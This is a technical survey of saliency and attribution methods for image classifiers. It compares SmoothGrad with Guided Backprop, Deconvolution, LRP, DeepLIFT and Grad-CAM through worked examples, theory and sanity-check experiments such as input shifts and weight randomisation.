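An ordinary backward pass starts with a signal of 1 at the class score and carries it back to the pixels layer by layer. At a weighted sum, each input receives the signal multiplied by its own weight, and an input that feeds several units adds up what it receives from them. At a ReLU, the signal passes unchanged if the unit was on during the forward pass and otherwise becomes zero. The values that reach the pixels are the exact derivatives of the class score. SmoothGrad repeats this calculation unchanged on noisy inputs. Deconvolution, Guided Backprop, LRP and DeepLIFT replace one or more of the steps with another rule, while Grad-CAM keeps the steps but stops at a late layer.

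Some replacement rules are less arbitrary than others. LRP and DeepLIFT divide a fixed quantity, such as the class score, among the inputs, so their rules must make the attributions sum to that quantity. Deconvolution and Guided Backprop discard negative signals without any such constraint on the sum of what remains.

### Discarding negative signals

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used Deconvolution to show which pattern in a picture activates a given unit inside a network. The user sets all other activations in that unit's layer to zero and runs the network's components in reverse. At each max-pooling layer, the reverse pass puts each value back at the position that held the maximum. These positions, called switches, are recorded during the forward pass. At each ReLU, the method applies a ReLU to the backward signal, so only positive values continue, whether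 or not the unit was active in the forward pass.

Guided Backprop comes from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which proposed networks made only of convolutions. Such networks have no max-pooling and hence no switches, and without switches Deconvolution failed completely. Guided Backprop worked equally well with and without them. It applies the ordinary gradient's test and Deconvolution's test together. Write $z$ for the sum that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ for the signal that arrives at it on the way back:

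| Method | Signal that continues below the ReLU |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $R$ if $z > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvolution | $R$ if $R > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Guided Backprop | $R$ if $z > 0$ and $R > 0$, otherwise 0 |

To decide which values to set to zero at a ReLU, the gradient method uses information from the layers below and Deconvolution uses information from the layers above, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) points out. Guided Backprop applies both tests, so a pixel shows up in its map only if it supplies positive evidence all the way up the network. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) gives this as the reason these maps contain many more zeros than gradient maps. Neither Deconvolution nor Guided Backprop can identify a negative influence on the output, which Wang and colleagues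 call a clear drawback in their 2024 review.

A network with one input and two units is enough to see what goes missing:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

At $x = 2$, units A and B are both on and receive backward signals of +1 and −3. The gradient is their sum, −2, so raising $x$ lowers the score. Guided Backprop sets the −3 to zero and returns +1, which has the wrong sign.

Now wrap both methods in SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$. Unit A is on for 97.72% of the noisy copies and unit B for 84.13%, which gives

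$$\text{gradient:}\quad 0.9772 - 3 \times 0.8413 = -1.547$$

$$\text{Guided Backprop:}\quad 0.9772 - 0 = +0.977$$

Averaging does not restore the negative evidence, because the backward rule removes it from every copy before averaging. Changing the noise level would not help, because the wrapped Guided Backprop value is the probability that unit A is on, which is positive for every $\sigma$, while the smoothed gradient at this point is negative for every $\sigma$. Deconvolution does not use the forward pass in this network, so it returns +1 for every input and adding noise has no effect.

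In this example, Guided Backprop computes the derivative of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is the network with unit B deleted. More generally, for any network with a single hidden layer, Guided Backprop gives the exact gradient of the network that remains after deleting every unit with a negative output weight. Wrapping Guided Backprop in SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a smoothed version of that smaller network.

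With more layers, there may be no function whose gradient is Guided Backprop's output. Take $f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$ with both inputs positive. Guided Backprop returns (1, 0) when $x_1 > x_2$ and (0, 0) otherwise. If this were the gradient of some function $g$, then $g$ would increase by 1 from (1, 0.5) to (2, 0.5) and stay constant along straight lines from there to (2, 3), then to (1, 3), and back to (1, 0.5). It would then have two different values at (1, 0.5), which is impossible. Averaging the output over noise does not make it the gradient of a function.

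The result also depends on how someone happened to write the network down. Splitting unit A into two copies, with output weights +2 and −1, leaves every score unchanged:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Guided Backprop now gives +2 at $x = 2$ instead of +1. The gradient is still −2, and SmoothGrad on the gradient still gives −1.547.

### Dividing up a total

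LRP, which dates from 2015, begins with the class score $f(x)$ as the relevance of the output unit. Each unit $j$ then hands its relevance $R_j$ down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. With $a_i$ for the activation of input $i$ and $w_{ij}$ for the weight between them, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

The shares add up to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, except that biases absorb part of it. In the two-unit network at $x = 2$, the score of −1 is the sum of 2 from unit A and −3 from unit B, and these become their relevances. Unit A passes its 2 to $x$. Unit B's sum was 2 from $x$ and −1 from its bias, so $x$ receives −6 and the bias receives +3. The input's total is −4, which adds up to −1 with the bias's +3. Gradient × input also gives −4. Wang and colleagues note that the two methods agree up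 to a scaling factor if one ignores the constant that LRP uses to avoid dividing by almost zero.

That constant matters in practice. If a unit receives 2.00 and −1.99, its inputs get shares of 200 and −199. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator, which limits such shares and absorbs some relevance. The αβ-rule keeps positive and negative contributions in separate accounts, each with its own denominator. Leaving biases out of the notation, and writing $[u]^+$ for $\max(u, 0)$ and $[u]^-$ for $\max(-u, 0)$, it is

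$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k [a_k w_{kj}]^+} - \beta\,\frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^-}{\sum_k [a_k w_{kj}]^-}\right) R_j$$

Conservation requires $\alpha - \beta = 1$ (*Playing the Network Backward*, 2026). Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ removes the negative contributions and gives the z⁺-rule. In the two-unit network, this rule sends the whole score of −1 back through unit A, even though A raised the score, and sends nothing through unit B. The input receives −1, so the rule satisfies conservation even though it discards the negative evidence.

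DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces derivatives with differences from a reference input that the user chooses. Under its Rescale rule, the multiplier for a ReLU is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference. Take 0 as the reference in the two-unit network. When $x$ goes from 0 to 2, unit A's output rises by 2, so its multiplier is 1. Unit B's input also rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but its output rises only by 1, so its multiplier is ½. The attribution is

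$$2 \times \big(1 \times 1 - 3 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\big) = -1 = f(2) - f(0)$$

Both units count here, and the attribution equals the change in the score. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) states this property, called summation-to-delta, for any number of features. Summation-to-delta is completeness with the reference as the baseline. DeepLIFT works with differences, so it can pass a signal back through a unit whose gradient is zero. It also needs only one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needs many.

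DeepLIFT has a second rule for ReLUs, RevealCancel, which tracks positive and negative changes separately and averages their effects over the two orders in which they can be added. The two rules can divide the same total differently. For the earlier function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), the Rescale rule assigns the whole rise of 1 to $x_1$, as Integrated Gradients does, while RevealCancel assigns ½ to each input.

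SmoothGrad can wrap DeepLIFT. As with Integrated Gradients, the attributions then sum to the mean score over the noisy copies minus the score at the reference. In the two-unit network, that sum is −1.241 instead of −1. DeepSHAP, a related method, averages DeepLIFT over many references without changing the input. According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), its attributions sum to the input's score minus the average score of the references.

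Attributions can add up to the correct total even when some of them have the wrong sign. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand to count pixels of certain colours, so they knew what every pixel contributed. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, and sometimes gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

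### Stopping at a late layer

A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each of which is a coarse grid that records where in the picture one learned filter responded. Grad-CAM weights the maps of a late layer and adds them up. Write $A^k$ for feature map $k$ and $Z$ for the number of positions in its grid. As Sarpong and Commey write it, the weight is the class score's derivative averaged over all positions, and the heatmap is the positive part of the weighted sum:

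$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The software then enlarges $L$ to the size of the picture. Grad-CAM uses ordinary derivatives, so it is not a modified-backward method, although people often list it with those methods. By convention it uses the last convolutional layer, as a compromise between what the filters detect and how precisely their maps locate it. In ResNet-50, a common classifier, that layer's maps are 7 × 7, so a smooth heatmap over the whole picture comes from 49 numbers.

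Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions within one input, whereas SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the input and keeps each pixel separate. Grad-CAM's averaging can lose information. Suppose a feature map has activation 1 at two positions, with derivatives +1 and −1. The derivatives average to zero, so the map gets zero weight and contributes nothing anywhere. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative, so the map contributes +1 at one position and −1 at the other.

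Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes negative evidence by design. In the hand-built network, Zhang and colleagues found that Grad-CAM recovered most of the pixels that contributed positively, but enlarging the map blurred it, so it also included some irrelevant pixels.

### Guided Backprop as image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) asked why Guided Backprop produces such crisp images. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, they proved that in a simple network it approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class is being explained. The network has one layer of convolutional filters, a ReLU, and a layer that combines the results into class scores. All the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with standard deviation $c$, and the number of filters is large.

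The argument goes as follows. Take one patch $y$ of the picture and a random filter $w$. The filter's ReLU is on if $w \cdot y > 0$, which selects the half of all filters that point roughly towards the patch. Their average therefore points exactly towards it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w \cdot \mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

The backward pass adds up these filters, each multiplied by its output weight. For the plain gradient, the output weights are positive and negative equally often, so the terms cancel and the map is noise. Guided Backprop keeps only the positive output weights, so the terms reinforce each other and their sum is a copy of the patch, scaled to a standard length. This happens at every patch, and the overlapping copies make up the picture.

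Small filters are essential to recovering the image. About a thousand 3 × 3 colour filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. When Nie and colleagues replaced the convolutions with a fully connected layer, in which every unit takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 units recovered the image less well than 64 filters did in a convolutional network. Deconvolution does not test whether a unit was on, and it gives noise in the simple network. Adding max-pooling lets it recover the image too, because the switches mostly point to units that were on.

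The theorem suggests how SmoothGrad might make Guided Backprop maps look better without improving the explanation. If each map is roughly a copy of its noisy input, averaging fifty maps removes the added noise and leaves a cleaner copy of the photograph. Nie and colleagues did not study SmoothGrad, and this reasoning is exact only where their assumptions hold.

The argument is looser for trained networks, because their weights are not independent random numbers. Nie and colleagues proposed that the lower layers of the VGG-16 classifier filter out patches without edges or other useful patterns, and that Guided Backprop then recovers what is left. To explain why the result would be the same for every class, they compared histograms of the weights of two units in the first fully connected layer and found them very similar. This is weak support, because two units can have the same histogram of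 weights and still respond to quite different things.

Their experiments are more convincing. Across 10,000 ImageNet pictures, switching between two randomly chosen classes changed gradient maps far more than Guided Backprop maps. They also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot and the Guided Backprop map hardly at all. The change in the gradient map is weaker evidence that it explains the label than it seems, because gradient maps also change under tiny noise that leaves the label alone. But it is hard to see how Guided Backprop could explain the label if its map hardly changes when the label does.

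### Maps that lose touch with the later layers

The z⁺-rule has a similar weakness for a different reason. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (*When Explanations Lie*, 2019) wrote the rule's backward pass as a product of matrices, one per layer, with no negative entries. Each layer mixes the relevance it receives, and repeated mixing makes the results from different starting points look alike.

Suppose that a layer has two units and that every layer applies the same matrix:

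$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If all the relevance starts at the first unit, one step gives (0.7, 0.3), and if it starts at the second, (0.4, 0.6). Each further step multiplies the difference by 0.3. After five layers the two results are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430), so the map is practically the same wherever the relevance began. The last layers, which distinguish "cat" from "dog", can then do little more than rescale the map.

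By the general theorem, an infinite product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, which sends every vector to a multiple of the same vector. The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Since the entries cannot be negative, the last condition means that any two units share at least one contributing input. Fully connected layers satisfy this condition, but convolutions with 1 × 1 filters don't, because units at different positions have no inputs in common. With these filters, the convergence happens only within each position. Overlapping filters spread the convergence across positions more slowly.

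Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how closely the backward pass converges in them. They put two random relevance vectors into a late layer, ran each method's backward pass, and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They used 200 images on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network. Almost every modified rule they tested reached a similarity of at least 0.99. For the z⁺-rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the small network. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, the z⁺-rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical.

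Several rules escape, wholly or in part:

- LRP's basic rule does not converge, since in networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling it equals gradient × input, and the matrices behind it contain negative entries.
- DeepLIFT does not converge either, because positive and negative relevance can influence each other at every linear layer. When Sixt and colleagues disabled this exchange, DeepLIFT converged as their theory predicted.
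- The αβ-rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16 but gave rather noisy maps. The more usual setting of α = 2 and β = 1 converged.
- Composite LRP, which uses the basic rule in fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in convolutions, escapes only partly. On VGG-16 the late layers could make whole regions of the map brighter or darker but could not change the detail inside them. On ResNet-50 the composite did not solve the problem.

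The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backprop, because clipping the signal makes its backward pass non-linear. For that method, Sixt and colleagues rely on work by Nie and colleagues. The case Sixt and colleagues make against PatternAttribution, which learns its backward rule from data, is also mainly empirical.

SmoothGrad has this problem when it wraps the z⁺-rule, but not when it wraps the plain gradient. If a z⁺-rule map has fully converged, it is a fixed pattern for that input, multiplied by the class score. SmoothGrad then averages the patterns of the noisy copies, weighted by their scores. Choosing another class changes only the weights.

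### Replies from LRP's developers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, who include five of the six people who introduced LRP, objected to dismissing methods because their maps survive the randomisation of late layers. They did not dispute that an explanation should depend on the model's parameters. The similarity measure usually used in this test also rewards noisy maps. Their main argument splits the network into a lower part that extracts features and an upper part that classifies them. If the lower part does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot either, whatever the upper part does. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel zero attribution both before and after the upper layers are randomised, so the two maps should have some similarity.

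Binder and colleagues illustrated this on VGG-16 by randomising everything above layer 12. Lakes, grass and skin stayed irrelevant in the LRP maps, and maps computed from layer 12 alone had much the same structure. In a network with skip connections, randomising one layer left the class scores themselves correlated with the old ones, so there too a faithful map should change only partly. They also reported that Guided Backprop and several LRP variants clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients in a test that blurred the highest-ranked regions and measured how the score changed.

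This is a good argument against expecting maps to change completely, but the lower layers respond to both the cat and the dog, so it doesn't explain why the maps for the two classes should be almost the same. A z⁺ map may well be a decent guide to what the lower layers pick up but a poor guide to why the network prefers one class to another. Blurring tests on photographs with a single object would not reveal the difference. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a compatible interpretation, in which these maps represent the input information that the decision uses and are not scores for the individual inputs.

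*Playing the Network Backward*, which comes from institutes where several of LRP's developers work, treats the backward pass of a ReLU network as a game in which two players choose a route from the output to the inputs. It derives both the gradient and the whole αβ family from games of this kind. An input's attribution is the total weight of the routes that end there. When the late layers are random, the distribution of routes differs clearly from the trained network's, even where the heatmaps look alike. The backward pass therefore contains information about the late layers, but the heatmap loses much of it. The derivation shows that the αβ-rule has a definite mathematical meaning, although one can still ask why this game is the right one.

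### Where the choices enter

The table compares SmoothGrad applied to the plain gradient with the other methods. According to Sarpong and Commey, SmoothGrad needs one backward pass per noisy copy, while each of the other methods needs a single pass.

| Method | What it changes | Is the map the gradient of some function? | Needs access to the layers? | Cost | Can SmoothGrad wrap it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
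| SmoothGrad on the gradient | The inputs, and the averaging of maps | Yes, of the smoothed model, in the limit of many samples | No, input gradients are enough | $n$ backward passes | Yes, but a second round only amounts to a larger σ |
| Deconvolution | The ReLU rule, and pooling through switches | Not in general | Yes | One backward pass | Yes, but negative signals stay lost |
| Guided Backprop | The ReLU rule | Not in general | Yes | One backward pass | Yes, but negative signals stay lost |
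| LRP | The rule at every layer | Not in general | Yes, with a rule for each type of layer | One backward pass | Yes, and the total shifts to the mean noisy score, less what biases absorb |
| DeepLIFT | Derivatives become differences from a reference | Not in general | Yes, with a rule for each type of layer | One backward pass, plus a forward pass on the reference | Yes, and the total shifts in the same way |
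| Grad-CAM | The layer at which the backward pass stops | No, though its weights are averages of true derivatives | Yes, to one late layer | One partial backward pass | Yes |

LRP needs a new rule for each new kind of layer. Transformers, for instance, contain normalisation and attention steps that break LRP's conservation unless the rules treat them specially, and researchers have proposed several competing treatments. SmoothGrad applied to the gradient needs no new rules as long as software can differentiate the model.

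SmoothGrad also depends on a choice that its mathematics doesn't settle, so it would be wrong to call it principled and the modified rules arbitrary. The identity with the smoothed model holds for every noise level, which leaves open which smoothed model should stand in for $f$, and the choice can reverse the sign of the result. In the two-unit network at $x = 0.8$, only unit A is on and the gradient is +1. SmoothGrad gives +0.932 with $\sigma = 0.1$ and −0.474 with $\sigma = 1$, because the larger noise often switches on unit B. Each value is the exact slope of the model smoothed at that noise level.

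The user also chooses the shape of the noise and how to combine the maps. Sarpong and Commey's formula for SmoothGrad takes absolute values before averaging, whereas the formula from Smilkov and colleagues does not. At $x = 2$ with $\sigma = 1$, SmoothGrad-Squared gives 3.50, which shows that unit B's influence is large but not that it is negative. The wrapper can therefore discard signs, as Guided Backprop does in the backward pass.

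SmoothGrad users choose which inputs to include and how to combine their maps, and they can vary both without knowing how the network is built. Methods that modify the backward pass require choosing how credit moves between units. The effects of these choices depend on the architecture and can compound from layer to layer. Wrapping a modified rule in SmoothGrad requires both sets of choices.

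## Visual comparisons and tests with altered inputs or models

The first evidence that wrapping an attribution method in SmoothGrad helps came from people looking at heatmaps. Later, researchers altered an input or a network in a way that let them predict how a good heatmap should respond, then checked whether the actual heatmap did so.

### The 2017 visual study

Smilkov and colleagues worked mainly with Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, and judged maps by whether they were coherent and discriminative. A coherent map highlights the object and leaves the background dark. A discriminative map depends on the class, so in a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should highlight the monkey rather than the spoon.

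"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" compares the coherence of maps by visual inspection of a random sample of 200 images. SmoothGrad on the plain gradient looked consistently more coherent than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Guided Backprop gave the sharpest maps but failed on some images, especially those with uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most. The paper doesn't count how often each method did better or give a numerical score, but maps for more than 200 images are online.

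The evidence on discriminativity is thinner. For some images with at least two recognisable objects, Smilkov and colleagues computed a map for each of two classes, scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other. SmoothGrad separated the objects best and Guided Backprop worst, but they could not explain why Guided Backprop did so badly. Nie and colleagues later gave a likely reason: if Guided Backprop returns nearly the same map for both classes, subtraction leaves almost nothing.

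The claim that SmoothGrad can augment any gradient-based method is based on tests with two methods, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. Smilkov and colleagues judged that both produced more coherent maps when combined with SmoothGrad. This is weak evidence, because a coherent map may not be faithful to the model. If Nie and colleagues are right that Guided Backprop recovers the input image, adding SmoothGrad may only produce a cleaner copy of that image.

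"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that training a network on noisy images gives cleaner maps, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gives the cleanest. Training with noise changes the network, however, so the cleaner maps may accurately describe a smoother function.

### How display choices affect the comparison

Absolute values make background noise more visible. Suppose the derivatives in an empty patch of sky scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. In a signed colour scheme, the patch looks mid-grey from a distance, but the absolute values average 0.80, so it looks hazy when they are displayed. If the derivatives vary independently between noisy copies, averaging them over fifty copies before taking absolute values lowers that figure to about 0.11. Part of SmoothGrad's visible advantage therefore depends on displaying absolute values.

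Capping pixel values affects the comparison by changing the contrast of the maps. If one pixel has the value 100 and the object's pixels are around 5, the object appears at 5% of full brightness, but a cap at 10 raises this to 50%. Inception v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, so a cap at the 99th percentile sets about 900 pixels to full brightness. A SmoothGrad map averaged from fifty maps will usually have fewer extreme values than a single gradient map, so without the cap, the plain gradient map could look worse merely because it is darker.

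Multiplying by the image can produce a convincing picture even without information from the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) multiplied an input by random numbers instead of its gradient and found that the input's structure dominated the result. The effect was strongest for sparse images, such as handwritten digits on a black background. Applying SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients does not remove this problem. Every noisy map still contains the photograph as a factor, so a viewer who sees a bird in the average cannot tell how much of it came from the classifier.

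### Shifting the input without changing the prediction

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, built pairs of networks that do the same thing to differently coded pictures. They took a trained network and added a fixed pattern $m$ to every input, $x_2 = x_1 + m$. They then changed the bias of each first-layer unit to cancel the addition:

$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w\cdot x_2 + b_2 = w\cdot x_1 + b_1$$

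Every later value in the network, including the class scores, stays the same, and so does the gradient with respect to the input. Kindermans and colleagues argued that a reliable attribution map should also stay the same.

The experiment used MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and a three-layer network that reached 98.3% accuracy. The original pixel values ranged from 0 for black to 1 for white. With $m = -1$ at every pixel, the second network received the same digits with values from −1 to 0. The table includes PatternNet, a method related to PatternAttribution that propagates signal patterns learned from data backward through the network.

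| Base method | Map after the shift | Map after the shift, wrapped in SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Same | Same |
| Guided Backprop | Same | Same |
| PatternNet | Same | Same |
| Gradient × input | Different | Different |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Different | Different |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Same | Same |
| LRP | Different | Different |
| PatternAttribution | Same | Same |

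SmoothGrad never changed the outcome, and its averaging explains why. If both networks' inputs get the same noise, each noisy copy $x_1 + \varepsilon$ for the original network has a counterpart $x_1 + m + \varepsilon$ for the shifted one. If the base method returns equal maps for every such pair, the averages are equal too. With separate random draws, the averages would differ only by sampling error.

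Gradient × input gives unequal maps, and averaging preserves the discrepancy. For the shifted network, the entry for feature $i$ on one noisy copy is

$$(x_i + m_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x$ and $f$ are the original input and model. Compared with the original network, the average therefore contains an extra

$$m_i\,\frac{\partial f_\sigma(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

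which is the shift times the SmoothGrad map. Take $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x = 0.5$, with a shift of −1. Gradient × input changes from 0.5 to −0.5. Wrapped with $\sigma = 1$, it changes from 0.698 to 0.006. SmoothGrad has smoothed the discrepancy but hasn't removed it.

Whether the discrepancy is an error depends partly on how one interprets the baseline. Zero stands for black before the shift and white afterwards, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline compares the digit with an all-black picture and then an all-white one, and one would expect the maps to differ. The black baseline passed the test because Kindermans and colleagues set it to the smallest pixel value after the shift, which moved it along with the input. When they added a checkered pattern instead of a constant, no uniform baseline could match the shift, and the checks appeared in the maps. A user who added the same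 pattern to the baseline would recover the original map exactly. Gradient × input has no adjustable baseline, and Kindermans and colleagues designed a shift to make its map show a cat.

Passing the test doesn't show much about a method either. Guided Backprop passes because the shift changes neither the weights nor which units are on. Kindermans and colleagues added that the gradient, Guided Backprop and PatternNet would all fail if the two networks had different weights but identical predictions. This is true of Guided Backprop, as the earlier example of splitting one unit into two showed, but not of the gradient, because networks that compute the same function have the same derivatives.

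### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues altered the network much more drastically. They replaced the learned weights with random ones in steps, from the class scores down towards the pixels, until nothing learned remained. After each step, they recomputed the map for the same picture and compared it with the original map. Inception v3 took 17 steps. They repeated the test on smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In a second version, they randomised only one layer at a time. They reasoned that a method useful for finding faults in a model should give a different map when the model loses what it learned.

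The tests measured similarity between attribution maps in several ways. Rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels, using either signed or absolute attribution values. The structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure from image processing, compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks' layers, the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but Guided Backprop's did not change on any network, no matter how many layers were randomised. For an X-ray from a competition to estimate children's bone age, the Guided Backprop maps from a trained network and a completely random one were practically indistinguishable. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and rank correlations of absolute values stayed high,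 but those of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Adebayo and colleagues plotted SmoothGrad's results in the weight test but did not say in the text whether it passed. They did discuss SmoothGrad in a companion test, in which they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network predicts new pictures no better than chance. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both changed substantially between the network trained on the correct labels and this one. Guided Backprop still assigned positive importance to most of the digit.

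SmoothGrad applied to the plain gradient should respond to changes in the weights, because its expected map is the gradient of the smoothed model, and changing the weights generally changes that model. In a linear model, the SmoothGrad map and the plain gradient both equal the weights, so randomising the weights randomises both maps equally.

The same paper shows why a map may look sensible in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position, and a final sum. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are on. This pattern is the same throughout an even patch of sky, so the map is flat there, but it changes at an edge, where the map shows a line. Averaging over noise replaces each unit's on-or-off state with its probability of being on. Those probabilities are equal across the sky and different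 near the edge, so the edge still appears in the SmoothGrad map. For this network, the maps from SmoothGrad, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all resemble an edge detector's output. A clean outline is therefore poor evidence that a method has recovered anything the network learned.

### Shared errors and varying errors

Suppose that each noisy map consists of a desired map $T$, an error $B$ that is the same on every copy, and an error $E_k$ that varies between copies and is zero on average. Then SmoothGrad returns

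$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} A(x+\varepsilon_k) = T + B + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} E_k$$

Increasing the number of samples $n$ shrinks the last term but does not reduce $B$. If the varying errors have a nonzero average, that average is part of $B$.

A similar argument applies to the weight test. Write $A_f$ and $A_g$ for the base method's maps on a trained network $f$ and a randomised network $g$. By the triangle inequality,

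$$\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[A_f(x+\varepsilon)] - \mathbb{E}[A_g(x+\varepsilon)] \big\rVert \le \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert A_f(x+\varepsilon) - A_g(x+\varepsilon)\big\rVert$$

If Guided Backprop's map for each noisy copy barely changes when the model's weights are randomized, SmoothGrad's average of those maps can barely change either. Adebayo and colleagues showed that the maps barely change for ordinary images. Adding moderate noise to those images is unlikely to make the maps sensitive to the weights, though their experiment doesn't rule that out.

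The inference is limited because nobody observes $T$ directly. SmoothGrad can remove errors that vary between noisy copies, but it also removes real information that varies between them, and a user cannot tell the two apart from the formula. VarGrad removes $B$, but it also removes any constant signal.

### Criticism and revision of the weight test

The first dispute was about whether to keep the signs of attributions when comparing explanations. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues claimed that random and trained networks give visually and quantitatively similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods* (2018), which, according to Binder and colleagues, showed that Integrated Gradients passes the test if the signs are kept. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*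 therefore included comparisons with and without signs.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of tasks. Because an MNIST picture contains only a digit, a trained network's map should highlight the digit, and a random network may also respond to it. The two maps can then agree even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the network.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to recognise only the one from a chosen group of classes. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop both highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different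 maps for a random network.

This refutes the idea that Guided Backprop is an edge detector with no connection to training. It is consistent with the evidence that the method neglects late layers, because training could also alter the early layers in these experiments. Guided Backprop's maps could change with those layers and still be the same for two classes within one network. The results are also example pictures, so they rely on the same kind of visual judgement as the 2017 study.

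A third criticism is about the similarity score. Write $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ for the variances of two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ for their covariance, and $C_2$ for a small constant. One factor of SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

If the two maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the score is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result in this test. A method that returned new random numbers every time would therefore do very well. Binder and colleagues proved that zero covariance minimises the expected score among maps with fixed patch averages and no negative covariance. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with random Gaussian maps and found an average SSIM of 0.00027.

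Binder and colleagues concluded that the randomisation test gives noisy gradients an unfair advantage, which SmoothGrad shares to a lesser degree. They argued that randomised upper layers tend to preserve the importance of strongly active regions. Their theorem covers a unit that receives two equally large groups of inputs, where every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the weights are random, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution. A map that still highlights the strongly active regions after randomisation may therefore be correct. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether a map responds to randomisation at all, and not to rank methods that do.

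Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to reduce the advantage of noisy maps by applying SmoothGrad's procedure to every method in the test. They averaged each method's maps over 50 noisy inputs, both before and after randomising the weights, and started the randomisation at the lowest layers. Similarity to the original map rose strongly for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which counts as a worse result. It barely changed for Guided Backprop and LRP with the z⁺-rule.

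For example, suppose the trained and random networks' maps share a part with variance 1, and each also has unrelated noise with variance 9. If we ignore the constant, the SSIM factor is $2/(10+10) = 0.1$. Averaging fifty copies with independent noise leaves the shared part unchanged but reduces the noise variance to 0.18, which raises the factor to 0.85. For a method with a noise variance of only 0.1, averaging raises the factor from 0.91 to nearly 1, which is hard to see on a plot.

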